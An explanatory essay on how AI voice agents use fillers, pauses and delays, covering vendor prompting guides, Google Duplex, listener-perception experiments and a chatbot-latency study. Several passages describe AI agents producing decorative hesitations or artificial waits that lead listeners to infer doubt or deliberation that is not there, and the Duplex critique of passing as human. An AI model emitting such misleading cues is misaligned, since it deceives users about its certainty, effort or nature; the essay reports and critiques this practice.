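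### Written into the instructions

Many phone agents chain three programs. One transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third reads the reply aloud. *Prompting voice agents to sound more realistic*, a guide from LiveKit, which makes tools for such agents, attributes their stiff sound to the language model, which has learned to produce clean, grammatical writing. The guide recommends asking for messier writing in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts.

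KugelAudio's *Voice Agent Prompting* sets a quota of 2 to 4 fillers a turn, some of them mid-sentence. The developer picks the list of fillers to suit the brand. An agent for casual customer support gets "um", "uh", "well", "so" and "you know", while a medical one gets phrases such as "let me see" and "one moment". The sample prompt also includes the instruction "If a turn comes out perfectly polished, add a filler and try again."

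KugelAudio also limits each turn to one or two short sentences. If a turn has 20 words, the quota works out to 100 to 200 fillers per 1,000 words. The most hesitant speaker in the London–Lund corpus produced 88.5. The comparison is a little unfair because KugelAudio's lists include words like "so" that Clark and Fox Tree did not count as fillers, but even half the quota would put an agent at the high end of the human range.

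A quota also removes most of the information fillers could give the listener about doubt. If every turn contains fillers, they accompany every answer, right or wrong, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The number of fillers could still vary, but KugelAudio's template lowers it only for terse callers. When the caller's last three turns average under eight words, the agent should drop to one filler. Under the template, an unsure agent should express doubt by saying that it can't help, and should not guess.

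At the end of one of KugelAudio's sample calls, the agent says the booking is done and continues, "Your reference is, let me see, K dash four nine two two." In KugelAudio's recommended workflow, the agent reads out the reference only after the booking tool has run, so it already has the number. A caller would imagine someone looking for it on a screen, but "let me see" is decorative and doesn't cover a delay.

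LiveKit labels "I can definitely handle that for you" a bad version and rewrites it as "Yeah, um so, I can do that, no problem." The rewrite drops "definitely" and adds an "um", although the agent is equally able to do the task in both versions. LiveKit also calls for a 300-millisecond pause after every standalone "um", because an agent that continues at full speed sounds fake. People pause less regularly, and often carry straight on after an "um".

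LiveKit also tells developers to have the agent narrate its lookups, with lines like "Hmm, let me just check that" and a half-second pause. This hesitation is meant to cover a delay, but the example sets the pause's length before the lookup begins. An agent that follows the example closely will sound equally busy whether the search takes a tenth of a second or three seconds.

Phonic, another maker of voice agents, gives the opposite advice about style. Its models already speak with disfluencies "when natural", according to Phonic's *Prompting Guide*, so developers should add style rules only where they want something different. The hesitation comes from the company's training, so a developer who never thought about fillers will ship an agent that uses them. In Phonic's sample call, a restaurant host says "Let me check that for you — one sec" during an actual search of the reservation system,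 then offers two times.

None of the three companies tells developers to make fillers more likely when an answer is less certain, though deployed agents may not behave as the companies advise. LiveKit refers to its own experiments but gives no figures. It warns that models often ignore requests for pauses or put them in every sentence. KugelAudio calls the model's behavior probabilistic and recommends replaying 30 to 100 test turns after every change to the prompt.

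### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make appointments. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explained that it used some "hmm"s and "uh"s to cover the join between two very different units of sound, and others during what they call synthetic waits, to signal that it was still processing. Google's engineers also sometimes made Duplex reply more slowly than it needed to, for example after a complicated sentence, because this felt more natural.

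Some of Duplex's hesitation was also close to being uncertainty-linked. People who say "hello?" expect an answer at once, so in extreme cases Duplex skipped its main network and used rougher methods to reply in under 100 milliseconds. These quick replies usually sounded more hesitant, in imitation of someone who has only partly understood the other speaker. A receptionist who took this hesitation to mean that the caller hadn't quite followed would probably have been right. But the need for speed triggered the hesitation, not an estimate of the chance of error, and Leviathan and Matias do not report how often the quick replies were wrong.

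The demonstration caused an outcry. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who accused Google of "adding 'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end". Google replied that it was designing Duplex with disclosure built in and that the audience had seen an early demo.

Scott Huffman, a vice president of engineering at Google, defended the fillers a few weeks later. In remarks reproduced by the blogger John Gruber (2018), he said they were not there to trick anybody but "play a key part in progressing a conversation between humans". Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* also quotes him as saying that Google had tried a plainly digital voice and that many people hung up or didn't complete the task. This is weak evidence for the fillers themselves, because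 Google gave no numbers and a voice can sound unnatural for many reasons besides a lack of "um".

Engadget (2018) reported that politeness is another reason Duplex hesitates. If a restaurant repeats the wrong number of people, Duplex says "Um, actually, it's for five", which sounds less antagonistic than "No, five people". Duplex has the number right when it hesitates, because the customer has already specified the size of the party.

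By the time of the public tests, Duplex introduced itself as the Google Assistant at the start of each call, which addressed the complaint that it was passing for a person. But it kept its "umms", and the introduction didn't help the receptionist tell whether an "um" came from politeness, a delay or Duplex's poor understanding of what the receptionist had just said.

### Talking while another model works

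Systems that look things up during a call have longer silences to fill than Duplex did. The simplest solution is to write the filler in advance. In NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a developer can attach a message to each tool, and the system speaks it as soon as it calls that tool. The developer chooses a message long enough to mask the expected delay, or leaves it out if the tool is fast. The model has learned to stay silent at this point, and the surrounding software inserts the message. This hesitation purely covers delay, since the caller hears the same words whether the tool then finds the right record, finds the wrong one or fails.

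OpenAI's GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026, composes what it says while it waits for a second model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) explains that the voice model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, it hands the question to the second model and keeps talking. OpenAI calls this delegation. The second model was GPT-5.5 at launch. Since September, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026), outside developers have been able to pair the voice model with a backend of their choice. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that the two models share the conversation's context but run separately.

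Suppose a patient phones a clinic that uses GPT-Live and asks, "Is there anything on Thursday afternoon?" The steps in this example follow OpenAI's documentation for developers who run their own backend.

GPT-Live processes the question as the patient speaks. Its instructions list what the backend can do, such as checking times and changing bookings. This request is on the list, so GPT-Live should send it to the backend. So far it has the patient's words, the earlier conversation and its instructions. It has no access to the calendar.

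The clinic's software then receives a notice that GPT-Live has delegated a request. The notice contains a time and an identifier but not the request itself, so the software has to work it out from a transcript, which may contain mistakes. If the transcript has "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday", the backend will search the wrong day.

Meanwhile GPT-Live acknowledges the request, perhaps with "Hmm, let me check Thursday for you." The developer can postpone this automatic acknowledgment, by 800 milliseconds in OpenAI's example, and can cancel it by sending a silent update in time. Any acknowledgment comes before the search has returned anything, so the "hmm" can't reflect a nearly full afternoon, a misheard day or a fault in the booking system. At most it could reflect something about the question, for instance that such questions tend to be hard.

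While the search runs, the software can send GPT-Live short notes, which GPT-Live doesn't read aloud but can use if they become relevant. One of OpenAI's examples is "Checking Thursday availability. No appointment has been booked." If the patient asks whether the slot is theirs yet, GPT-Live can use that note to answer no. If the patient interrupts or changes the subject, GPT-Live stops speaking but the search continues.

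Finally, the software sends the result, marked to be said aloud, and GPT-Live rephrases it. A hesitation could reflect doubt about the answer only at this stage, and only if the backend has reported that doubt. Under OpenAI's suggested instructions, the backend should state when an outcome is unclear, but it need not estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

A smaller research system makes the same limit explicit. In Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking While Speaking*, a small model, the Talker, speaks to the user while a large one, the Reasoner, works out the answer and sends it over in pieces. Let h be the recent conversation, u the user's latest words, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ the phrases that the Talker has already spoken in this turn, and rᵢ a piece of the answer. The Talker produces its next phrase, tᵢ, from

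(h, u, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) if no piece has arrived

(h, u, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, rᵢ) if one has

The first line doesn't include the answer, so the Talker has to produce its opening filler without it. Srinivas and colleagues also enforced this in the training data. They used a language model to write sample conversations, but hints of the coming answer kept appearing in the earlier phrases. They had each conversation rewritten until it passed a series of automatic checks, some of which were meant to catch such hints. If someone asks the same question many times in the same context, they can't use the wording of the Talker's first filler to tell which of the Reasoner's answers are wrong.

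The *number* of filler phrases, however, does depend on how slow the answer is, because the system adds another whenever the Talker has run out of things to say and no new piece has arrived. If the Reasoner's slow answers are wrong more often than its quick ones, a long run of filler would be a sign of error. If the Reasoner is slow mainly because it is checking a reliable source, a long run would instead suggest a correct answer, as with the lookup machine in the worked example.

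### OpenAI's two guides

OpenAI gives different advice about hesitation for different voice models. In its guide to gpt-realtime-2, which can reason before it speaks and call tools itself, OpenAI recommends preambles, which are short spoken updates such as "I'll check that order now." The model should use one when a tool may take noticeable time or a request needs several steps, and skip it when the answer is immediate. OpenAI tells developers to keep the model from saying "Hmm..." or "Let me think..." and to have it describe the action, not its internal reasoning.

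OpenAI's stated reason is that badly used preambles turn into filler and make the wait seem longer. But the advice would also make a delay easier to interpret. A caller who hears "Hmm" has to guess why the answer is late, and doubt is an obvious guess, whereas "I'll look up your appointment details" gives the reason. A model that followed the rules for skipping preambles would mostly use them when it had work to do, so a preamble would be a fair sign of work, though not of doubt.

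OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* includes a sample persona named Jules, a whiteboard brainstorming partner who speaks with "a relaxed, musing cadence, and little thinking pauses". Despite their name, these pauses are decorative. They come from a style instruction, and GPT-Live could produce them with no work going on in the background. They probably do little harm in a brainstorming session, where a suggestion can't be wrong in the way an appointment time can.

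The guides differ partly because their settings differ. For code lookups, the GPT-Live guide has one persona that says only "Okay, looking it up" and then stays quiet until the result arrives, and a chattier one that may report progress but must never invent it. Elsewhere OpenAI recognizes that small sounds can reveal a judgment, since its sample tutor, who listens to a child or adult explain a fractions problem, must keep every "mm-hm" neutral about whether the answer is correct. There is no similar caution about Jules's pauses.

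OpenAI also warns GPT-Live developers not to take the words "I'm checking that" as proof that the backend is doing anything. The model can say this without delegating the task, which leaves the caller waiting for a search that hasn't started. The advice to name the action therefore helps only if the action happens. If no check follows, "I'll check that order now" is false, while "hmm" could still have several explanations. OpenAI tells developers to have the prompt request delegation explicitly, and to make GPT-Live wait for the backend's result before it states a price or confirms a booking.

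Ordinary users can hear this hesitation in ChatGPT's voices. For TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT's new voice*, published in August 2026, the journalist Becca Caddy talked with several of the voices for about 20 minutes and counted more than 100 fillers and conversational noises. Maple produced 20 "hmmms" in about five minutes. Arbor made fewer noises but paused in odd places.

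Her total comes to about five a minute, close to the Columbia lecturers' rate in interviews. But she also counted noises such as "ooooh" and "yeah, totally", many of which aren't hesitations, and her 20 minutes included her own side of the conversation. Her tally was informal, and she was listening for things that annoyed her. The differences between voices resemble what Wang and Székely found with Bark, though Caddy did not ask each voice the same questions. Outsiders can't tell where Maple's "hmmms" come from, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-Live's training data.

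Caddy was never convinced she was talking to a person. "I knew the hesitation wasn't genuine hesitation," she wrote, but she found herself talking more naturally in response and, eventually, more openly. She was discussing her priorities and the week ahead, and she does not mention trusting any answer less because it began with "hmmm".

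## Whether listeners hear doubt in a synthetic voice

Caddy knew that the "hmmms" in ChatGPT's voices weren't genuine. A machine's hesitations can mislead people about how sure it is only if some listeners take them as signs of doubt. Researchers have tested whether they do since at least 2007, mostly by adding pauses and fillers to synthetic speech and asking people how certain or competent the speaker sounds. Hesitant speech usually gets lower ratings. The main exception is the picture game run by Jacka and colleagues, in which users came to think somewhat less of a fluent agent but not of a hesitant one.

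### A weather service and a robot

In *Modeling and Perceiving of (Un)Certainty in Articulatory Speech Synthesis*, Wollermann and Lasarcyk (2007) played students short German dialogues, such as one in which a caller asks a telephone weather system about next week's weather and it answers "pretty chilly". The students rated the system's answer from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). The voice was produced by articulatory synthesis, which simulates airflow through a three-dimensional model of the mouth and throat. This method differs greatly from the one behind today's neural voices, but it let Wollermann and Lasarcyk change the timing and melody of an answer without changing the words.

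In their first experiment, the confident answers came after one second and ended on a falling tone. The doubtful ones came after 2.2 seconds and ended on a rising tone. The 38 students gave the confident answers a median of 4 and the doubtful ones a median of 3. For two of the three wordings they found both versions equally easy to understand, so unclear speech doesn't explain the lower ratings. (A technical fault had spoiled a sound in the third.)

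A second experiment, with 34 other students, added the cues one at a time. A rising tone alone lowered the median from 4 to about 3. Adding a longer response delay made no significant difference, which Wollermann and Lasarcyk suggest may be because people expect a machine to take longer than a person. When they also added a "hmmm", the median fell to 2. But the "hmmm" had 1.5 seconds of silence before it and another second after it, and no version had a filler without the other cues, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the filler.

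Lasarcyk, Wollermann and colleagues (2013) later varied the filler and the rising tone separately. Answers with both sounded more uncertain than answers with one, and neither cue was significantly stronger than the other. Ratings of uncertainty did not correlate significantly with ratings of naturalness, which makes it less likely that listeners were just reacting to an odd-sounding voice.

Wollermann, now publishing as Bellinghausen, then used a robot instead of the weather service. In *On the role of disfluent speech for uncertainty in articulatory speech synthesis* (Bellinghausen, Fangmeier and colleagues, 2019), 36 students listened to a research assistant show the robot pictures of fruit and vegetables and ask what it saw. The robot gave one-word answers such as "bananas". In the scenario, its confidence depended on picture quality, so there was an obvious reason it might be unsure.

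The researchers varied three things: an "äh" (the German "uh") lasting about a third of a second, a response delay of four seconds instead of one, and a rising tone. Each alone made the answer sound significantly more uncertain than the plain version, and all three together had more effect than any one alone. The delay had the least consistent effect. It added nothing significant to an "äh" on a falling tone, but it did add to the uncertainty when the tone also rose. A robot might need four seconds to analyze a picture, so the silence could indicate either processing or doubt.

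These experiments are good evidence that people can hear doubt in a voice they know is a machine's, but weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary use. The answers were one or two words long, the students' main job was to rate how uncertain they sounded, and the versions differed in little besides delivery. A student who hears a plain "bananas" and then "uh ... limes?" can guess what the researchers are interested in.

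### Voices that learned from unscripted speech

Articulatory synthesis can produce an "äh" only if somebody designs one. *Synthesising Uncertainty* (Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson, 2017) instead used a neural voice built entirely from spontaneous conversation. The voice could produce fillers, draw out words and vary its vocal effort, which is roughly the difference between speaking up and speaking softly. When listeners judged utterances that expressed the speaker's beliefs, fillers, drawn-out function words (short grammatical words such as "the") and low vocal effort all made the speaker sound less certain.

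The effect of a filler depended on whether the voice also drew out a word, and the effect of drawing out a word depended on vocal effort. A developer therefore can't work out how uncertain a voice will sound by assigning each cue a fixed amount of doubt and adding them up. Low vocal effort also sounds uncertain, so a company that chose a soft voice to soothe listeners could make every answer seem less sure, even with no fillers.

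Listeners can tell which word the doubt is about. *The greennn tree* (2019) tested sentences like "search for the green tree" with the color word lengthened. When the beginning of "green" was stretched, listeners mostly thought the speaker was unsure of the color, and when the end was stretched, they thought the speaker was unsure about the tree. A system that stretched words at random could therefore make listeners doubt a part of the sentence that was reliable.

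The position of a filler matters too. In *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (2022), Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues trained a neural voice on 25 unscripted monologues by a male speaker of Irish English. They used it to generate eight "I think" sentences with an "uh" at the start ("Uh, I think that's the more accurate version"), with one in the middle ("I think that's the more uh, accurate version") and without one. They produced each version at three pitch levels and three speaking rates, for a total of 216 clips. Thirty-five people rated the clips on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident", and the analysis used ratings from 34 of them.

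Listeners rated clips as least confident when they had a filler in the middle, high pitch and slow speech, and as most confident when they had no filler, low pitch and fast speech. Clips with an "uh" at the start were rated between those with a mid-sentence "uh" and those with none. The filler had the largest effect, with an F statistic of 598, compared with 99 for pitch and 52 for rate. F compares the differences that a feature makes with the unexplained variation in the ratings. These figures depend partly on how much the researchers varied each feature. The slow clips averaged 3.24 syllables a second and the fast ones 3.84, a modest difference, and a larger one might have had a bigger effect.

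The slider also makes an effect of the filler easier to find, because an "uh" is itself a hesitation. A listener who moves the slider toward "very hesitant" may only be describing what they heard, without judging what the speaker knows.

Elmers, O'Mahony and Székely (2023), in *Synthesis after a couple PINTs*, avoided this problem by asking listeners "How certain does the speaker sound?" They trained their voice on about three hours of lectures by a Yale lecturer who spent about 40% of the time pausing, breathing, clicking the tongue or saying "uh" and "um". Fifty British listeners heard the voice give opinions about paintings and rated its certainty from 1 to 7.

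Plain sentences averaged 5.90. A long silence lowered the average to 4.31, and a short silence with an "um" lowered it to 3.72. Brennan and Williams had found the same order in people, whose answers sound less sure after a filler than after a silence. Unlike Brennan and Williams, however, Elmers and colleagues do not report matching the silence and the filler for length.

They had also expected listeners to rate the voice as more certain when a tongue click and a breath followed the "um", since people sometimes click when they have found the word they were looking for. The rating was 3.51, not significantly different from the rating for the "um" alone. Perhaps listeners heard doubt in the "um" but did not take the click as a sign that the speaker had found the word, or perhaps the synthetic click was too unlike a human one.

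A drop of two points on a seven-point scale is large, and a developer could cause it by accident. Elmers and colleagues trained a second version of the voice on transcripts that left out all the pauses, breaths and fillers, yet these still took up 22% of its speaking time across five test sentences, compared with 38% in the lecturer's own recordings. Someone who gave this voice a fluent sentence to read could get back speech that sounded unsure.

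### From certainty to competence

In *Pardon my disfluency*, Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023) tested whether disfluency affects both how sure a speaker sounds in the moment and how competent they seem as a person. They trained a voice on nine hours of a technology podcast and used it to read 30- to 40-second extracts from science lectures and lessons in outdoor skills. Every clip in the first experiment repeated four or eight words, and half the clips had an "um" between the repeated words, as in "we'll um we'll discuss". Twenty listeners rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on competence, confidence, sincerity and friendliness, and on how far they would rely on the speaker as a teacher.

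Speakers sounded less confident in clips with "um", and listeners said they would rely on them less. Fillers had no significant effect on ratings of the speaker's general competence, but repetitions lowered them. Speakers who repeated eight words were generally rated worse than those who repeated four, and uncommon repetitions, such as "in um in", lowered ratings more than common ones, such as "the um the". Disfluency made no difference to how friendly the speaker seemed, although the researchers had expected it to make the speaker seem friendlier.

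Their results for sincerity are hard to interpret. According to the results section, clips with eight common repetitions sounded more sincere than clips with four, but according to the abstract and discussion, disfluency made speakers sound less sincere. Fillers alone had no overall effect on sincerity.

A second experiment used repetitions without fillers and did include fluent clips. Sixteen people gave the fluent speaker an average of 5.69 for general competence and the speaker with eight uncommon repetitions 3.38. For another 16, the same synthetic voice first apologized for being anxious. One of them commented that admitting to anxiety was a "classic public speaking mistake". This group's ratings ran from 5.19 down to 4.63, and the fluent clips did not differ significantly from any of the others. These listeners apparently attributed the repetitions to nerves.

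The synthetic voice could not be nervous, so listeners were excusing an artificial stumble for a reason that did not apply. With 16 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that listeners look for a cause when speech is rough instead of simply marking it down, and that they will accept a human cause even when the speaker is synthetic.

*Evaluating the Impact of Disfluencies on the Perception of Speaker Competence* (Kirkland, Włodarczak and colleagues, 2023) compared different kinds of stumble. Forty listeners heard definitions of scientific terms and rated the speaker's competence from 1 to 5. False starts, such as "is known um is called the Boltzmann constant", averaged 2.80, while three kinds of repetition averaged between 3.03 and 3.17. The definitions were all correct and the same in every version, so the differences came from delivery, as they did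 with the actress who recited scripted directions. Every clip contained an "um", so the experiment can't show what effect the "um" itself had.

### When an "uh" helps the listener

Listeners also use fillers to get ready for what comes next. *The Effect of Filled Pauses and Speaking Rate on Speech Comprehension* (Dall, Wester and Corley, 2014) measured this with reaction times. Thirty people each saw a word on a screen, then listened to a sentence and pressed a button as soon as they heard the word. Each sentence had two versions, one with an "uh", an "oh" or a repetition just before the word and one with a silent pause there instead.

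With recordings of real speakers, people took 532 milliseconds to respond after the disfluency and 571 after the silent pause. With a synthetic voice they took 555 and 540, which was not a significant difference. In a second experiment, with 32 people, the researchers matched the speed of the synthetic and natural speech. Disfluencies sped up responses to natural speech by about 22 milliseconds and slowed responses to synthetic speech by about 23, and both differences were significant.

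Dall and colleagues thought the synthetic voice's training data probably explained this. The voice had learned from people reading prepared sentences, which contained no fillers. To say "uh", it used the weak vowel from the middle of ordinary words, and some of its "uhs" were very long and others very short. The voice also used a vocoder, software that breaks speech down into numbers and rebuilds it, but the first experiment showed that this was not the cause. When recordings were passed through a vocoder, people still responded about 42 milliseconds faster after a disfluency.

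The voice used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that neural networks have since replaced. In his 2017 thesis, *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis Using Conversational Data and Phenomena*, Dall again concluded that the voices of the time could not reproduce the benefits of fillers, and he worked on better voices using recordings of free conversation. The 2014 result is best read as a finding about badly made "uhs", and it is weak evidence about voices like those of Székely and Kirkland, which learned their fillers from people who were actually hesitating.

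The reaction-time result also doesn't contradict the ratings. A reaction time measures how ready someone is for the next word, and a person can be slow to catch a word and still notice that the speaker sounds unsure. Wollermann and Lasarcyk's "hmmm" was entirely artificial, and listeners still rated the answers containing it as the least certain. With the older voices, people may have heard the doubt in a filler without getting the help that a human filler gives them in catching the next word.

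### A hesitant agent that kept its reputation

The result from Jacka and colleagues is harder to explain. They analyzed data from 56 of the 61 participants. Of those 56, 30 played with the fluent agent and 26 with the disfluent one. Players gave their first ratings before hearing the agent, so these ratings reflect what they expected of speech agents in general. They then played 30 rounds, including six for practice.

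Ratings fell for the fluent agent but held steady for the disfluent one. This difference was statistically clear but modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation that other effects in the analysis did not explain. Jacka and colleagues summarize the result by saying that the disfluent agent seemed more competent, but the follow-up tests they report compare each group with its own earlier ratings. It is safer to conclude that the disfluent agent met expectations and the fluent one fell short of them.

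Ratings of human-likeness and conversational flexibility did not differ significantly between the disfluent and fluent agents, so the effect did not come from the disfluent agent seeming more like a person. Jacka and colleagues had expected the disfluent agent to seem less competent. They suggest that hesitation suited the game because each player could see only part of the board, and a partner who never hesitated might have seemed out of touch with the situation.

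The researchers also recorded how players described pictures to the agent. Sometimes a player could see both the object and a larger version hidden from the agent, so the agent didn't need the word "small" to identify the object. Players with the disfluent agent seemed to say "small" somewhat more often in these cases, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference. If there was one, players might have thought the agent could handle the extra detail, or that it was struggling and needed help.

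### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments in which people rated a voice. "Not reported" means the researchers do not report telling listeners whether the speaker was a machine.

| Experiment | Source of the voice | What listeners were told | Listeners | Effect of hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wollermann and Lasarcyk | Simulated vocal tract | Weather system | 38 and 34 | Less certain |
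| Bellinghausen and colleagues | Simulated vocal tract | Robot | 36 | Less certain |
| Kirkland and colleagues (2022) | Unscripted monologues | Not reported | 34 | Less confident |
| Elmers and colleagues | Lectures | Not reported | 50 | Less certain |
| Kirkland and colleagues (2023) | Podcast | Not reported | 20 and 32 | Less confident; repetitions also less competent |
| Jacka and colleagues | Unscripted speech | Speech agent | 56 | Competence held steady; it fell for the fluent agent |

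Knowing that the speaker is a machine can't be the whole explanation, since the students who listened to the weather service and the robot knew this and still heard doubt. In *Pardon my disfluency*, Kirkland and colleagues write that their listeners attributed anxiety to speakers they knew were not real people, but they don't describe anything that would have ensured the listeners knew this.

In experiments that did not tell listeners the voice was synthetic, some may have taken the hesitant clips for recordings of a person and judged them accordingly. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) examined how people decide whether a voice in a phone-scam scenario is human. Participants overwhelmingly took fillers, pauses and stutters as signs of a person, and the majority was often wrong, mistaking synthetic voices for human ones and human voices for synthetic ones. The experiments without disclosure are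 therefore better evidence about phone calls from an unidentified voice than about conversations with a known assistant.

Voice quality could explain the slow reactions in Dall and colleagues' experiments, but not the result from the picture game, because the agent's voice, like the one in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, came from the spontaneous speech of an Irish man. The position of the fillers is a more promising explanation. The agent's fillers all came at the start of a description, and in Kirkland and colleagues' test, fillers at the start of a sentence had less effect on confidence than fillers in the middle. People also hesitate most at the start of a new stretch of speech, so an "um" there is unremarkable.

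Being able to compare hesitant and fluent speech probably matters as well. In most of the rating experiments, the same person heard both, often with the same words. Each of Jacka and colleagues' players met only one agent, so they could not compare a hesitant version with a fluent one. Kirkland and colleagues left fluent sentences out of their test of false starts because they feared that listeners would attend only to whether a clip was disfluent. Dall and colleagues suspected that the design of earlier tests had primed listeners to prefer sentences with fillers. If people notice hesitation mainly by contrast, clip ratings will exaggerate its effect on someone who uses one voice every day, although they could still hear the contrast if that voice hesitated only sometimes.

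A conversation also gives people more evidence for judging a speaker. Someone who hears a single opinion about a painting has little to judge the speaker by except the delivery. The game's players could see whether a description fitted a picture on the board, and after two dozen rounds they had good evidence of how useful their partner was. They never learned whether their choices were right, but a clear description of a hammer is useful with or without an "um" in front of it. This could explain why players' opinion of the disfluent agent didn't fall. It doesn't explain why their opinion of the fluent one did, and with about 30 people in each group, that finding needs repeating.

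The experiments also measured different things. Elmers and colleagues' listeners judged how certain a speaker sounded while making one statement. Jacka and colleagues' questionnaire covered competence and dependability as a conversation partner. The closest match to that questionnaire is the rating of general competence in Kirkland and colleagues' *Pardon my disfluency*. Fillers had no significant effect on that rating either, though with only 20 listeners the experiment could have missed a small one. Repetitions lowered the rating, but Jacka and colleagues' agent never repeated itself, so the Jacka and Kirkland experiments may agree more than they first appear to. In Kirkland and colleagues' experiment, fillers did lower how confident the speaker sounded and how willing listeners said they were to learn from it.

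## Delays taken as signs of thought or of lying

When a friend waits three seconds before answering a question, the likely reason depends on the question. If it was "What's the capital of Australia?", the friend probably isn't sure. If it was "Should I take the new job?", the friend is probably thinking it over, and an instant answer might have seemed careless. If it was "Did you like the dish I cooked?", the praise that follows may be a polite lie. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) begins with an example like the last one.

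The silence is the same each time, so the listener must be using the question to interpret it. Most of the experiments with synthetic voices asked people how certain or confident the speaker sounded, so they could not show whether the same people would have thought of doubt without being asked.

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes two earlier experiments in which people judged someone or their work more favorably for taking longer. In one, two people each found a wallet full of cash and kept it. Participants judged the one who decided slowly to be less dishonest, because the delay suggested a struggle with conscience. In the other, participants compared two paintings by the same artist and preferred the one they were told had taken 18 hours to paint rather than 4. Psychologists call this use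 of effort as a shortcut for judging quality the effort heuristic.

A pause can also help a speaker without the listener inferring anything about the speaker's mind. *The Power of Pausing*, a study of human conversation, reports that pauses give listeners room to voice agreement, and that listeners who do so judge the speaker more positively. A voice assistant that leaves gaps could get the same benefit by accident.

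### Waiting for a chatbot

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether a delay alone changes how people judge a machine's answers. They recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each did three tasks with a text chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan for a school platform. The rest asked the chatbot for advice, such as how to improve a reply to a friend who wanted to quit marketing and become an artist.

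The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer, and each participant had the same wait throughout. During it, they saw a pulsing cursor but no "thinking" label. The text then appeared at a fixed speed of 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

GPT-4o began writing as soon as it received a prompt, and the server held the text back until the set delay had passed. The longer waits therefore involved no extra work on the answer, which makes them "decorative" in the terms used for voice systems.

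After the last task, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about the chatbot's answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreement that the answers were thoughtful and took account of nuance averaged 5.76 with a 2-second wait, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. The ratings for the two longer waits were significantly higher than for the shortest but did not differ significantly from each other. Usefulness ratings were also significantly higher at 9 seconds (6.44) than at 2 seconds (6.19), but ratings at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either.

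The wait did not significantly affect the other five ratings, which covered clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, meeting expectations and trust. Agreement with "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" averaged between 5.80 and 6.19 across the groups.

The wait raised ratings of thoughtfulness by about a third of a point and accounted for roughly 4% of their variation. Tan and colleagues found no evidence that it also raised trust, but they could have missed an equally small effect because their sample was only large enough to reliably detect a somewhat larger one.

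Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait ran more than 20% over the intended one. This allowed an overrun of four seconds in the 20-second groups but only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second groups, so a slow connection would have disqualified people more easily in the 2-second groups. The exclusions may have left the groups slightly less comparable than random assignment would make them, although there is no reason to think that people with slow connections judge thoughtfulness differently.

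The length of the wait didn't noticeably change what people did. Those with creative tasks sent an average of 6.20 prompts and those seeking advice sent 5.14, whatever the delay. About 90% copied some of the chatbot's text, with no significant difference between delays. But the participants were being paid to finish three tasks, and they might have been less patient with a chatbot they could abandon.

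### What people thought the wait meant

When asked whether they had noticed a delay, 27% of participants said yes after 2-second waits, 66% after 9-second waits and 82% after 20-second waits. The 140 people who said yes then explained how the delay had affected them, and two coders sorted their answers into seven themes, which could overlap.

The most common response, from 63 people, was that the delay made little or no difference. Another 43, or about 31%, attributed the delay to the AI thinking or processing. One wrote that the AI was "gathering information to formulate a thoughtful response". Twenty suspected a technical problem, including one who wondered whether their internet connection had failed. Ten found the delay frustrating or distracting. None of the seven themes was that the chatbot was unsure of its answer.

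The delay misled the 43 people about deliberation, since a 20-second answer had no more thought behind it than a 2-second one. There is no sign that it also made them overestimate the chance of error. If anything, those who took the delay for thought expected better answers.

The 31% figure covers only people who noticed the delay. Tan and colleagues did not ask the other 100 how they interpreted the timing. Some of them may have taken a pause for thinking without regarding it as a delay, so the share of all participants who inferred deliberation was at least 18%.

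The guess was also reasonable, because reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, take longer over harder ones. Lai (2026) reports in *When AI Hesitates* that these models also work longer on information that defies common stereotypes than on information that confirms them, as people do. Users can therefore learn something from how long such a model takes. The participants mistakenly applied this to GPT-4o, which has no such reasoning stage and whose answers had been delayed on purpose.

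### A gain in trust that nobody measured

Some accounts of the experiment said that slower chatbots seem more trustworthy. One is Whatschat's *Study* (2026), a web article credited to Computerworld, whose headline continues "AI Chatbots Deliberately Slow Responses to Boost User Trust". The headline is wrong because Tan and colleagues found no significant difference in trust, and they slowed the chatbot themselves for the experiment. They did not report that any company does so. The article also says that participants "consistently rated slower answers as higher quality", which could suggest that people compared fast and slow answers, but each person experienced only one speed.

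The column *AI chatbots need ‘deception mode’* (2026) says that users perceive slow AI as better. This is too broad, because only two of the seven ratings rose, though the column does avoid claiming a gain in trust.

NYU Tandon's own account, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, correctly reports gains in thoughtfulness and usefulness. It also warns that people may place "undue trust" in slower systems, which is a possibility rather than a finding. But it quotes Tan as saying that a pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful, when the responses came from the same model but were not identical, because participants wrote their own prompts and GPT-4o answered them live.

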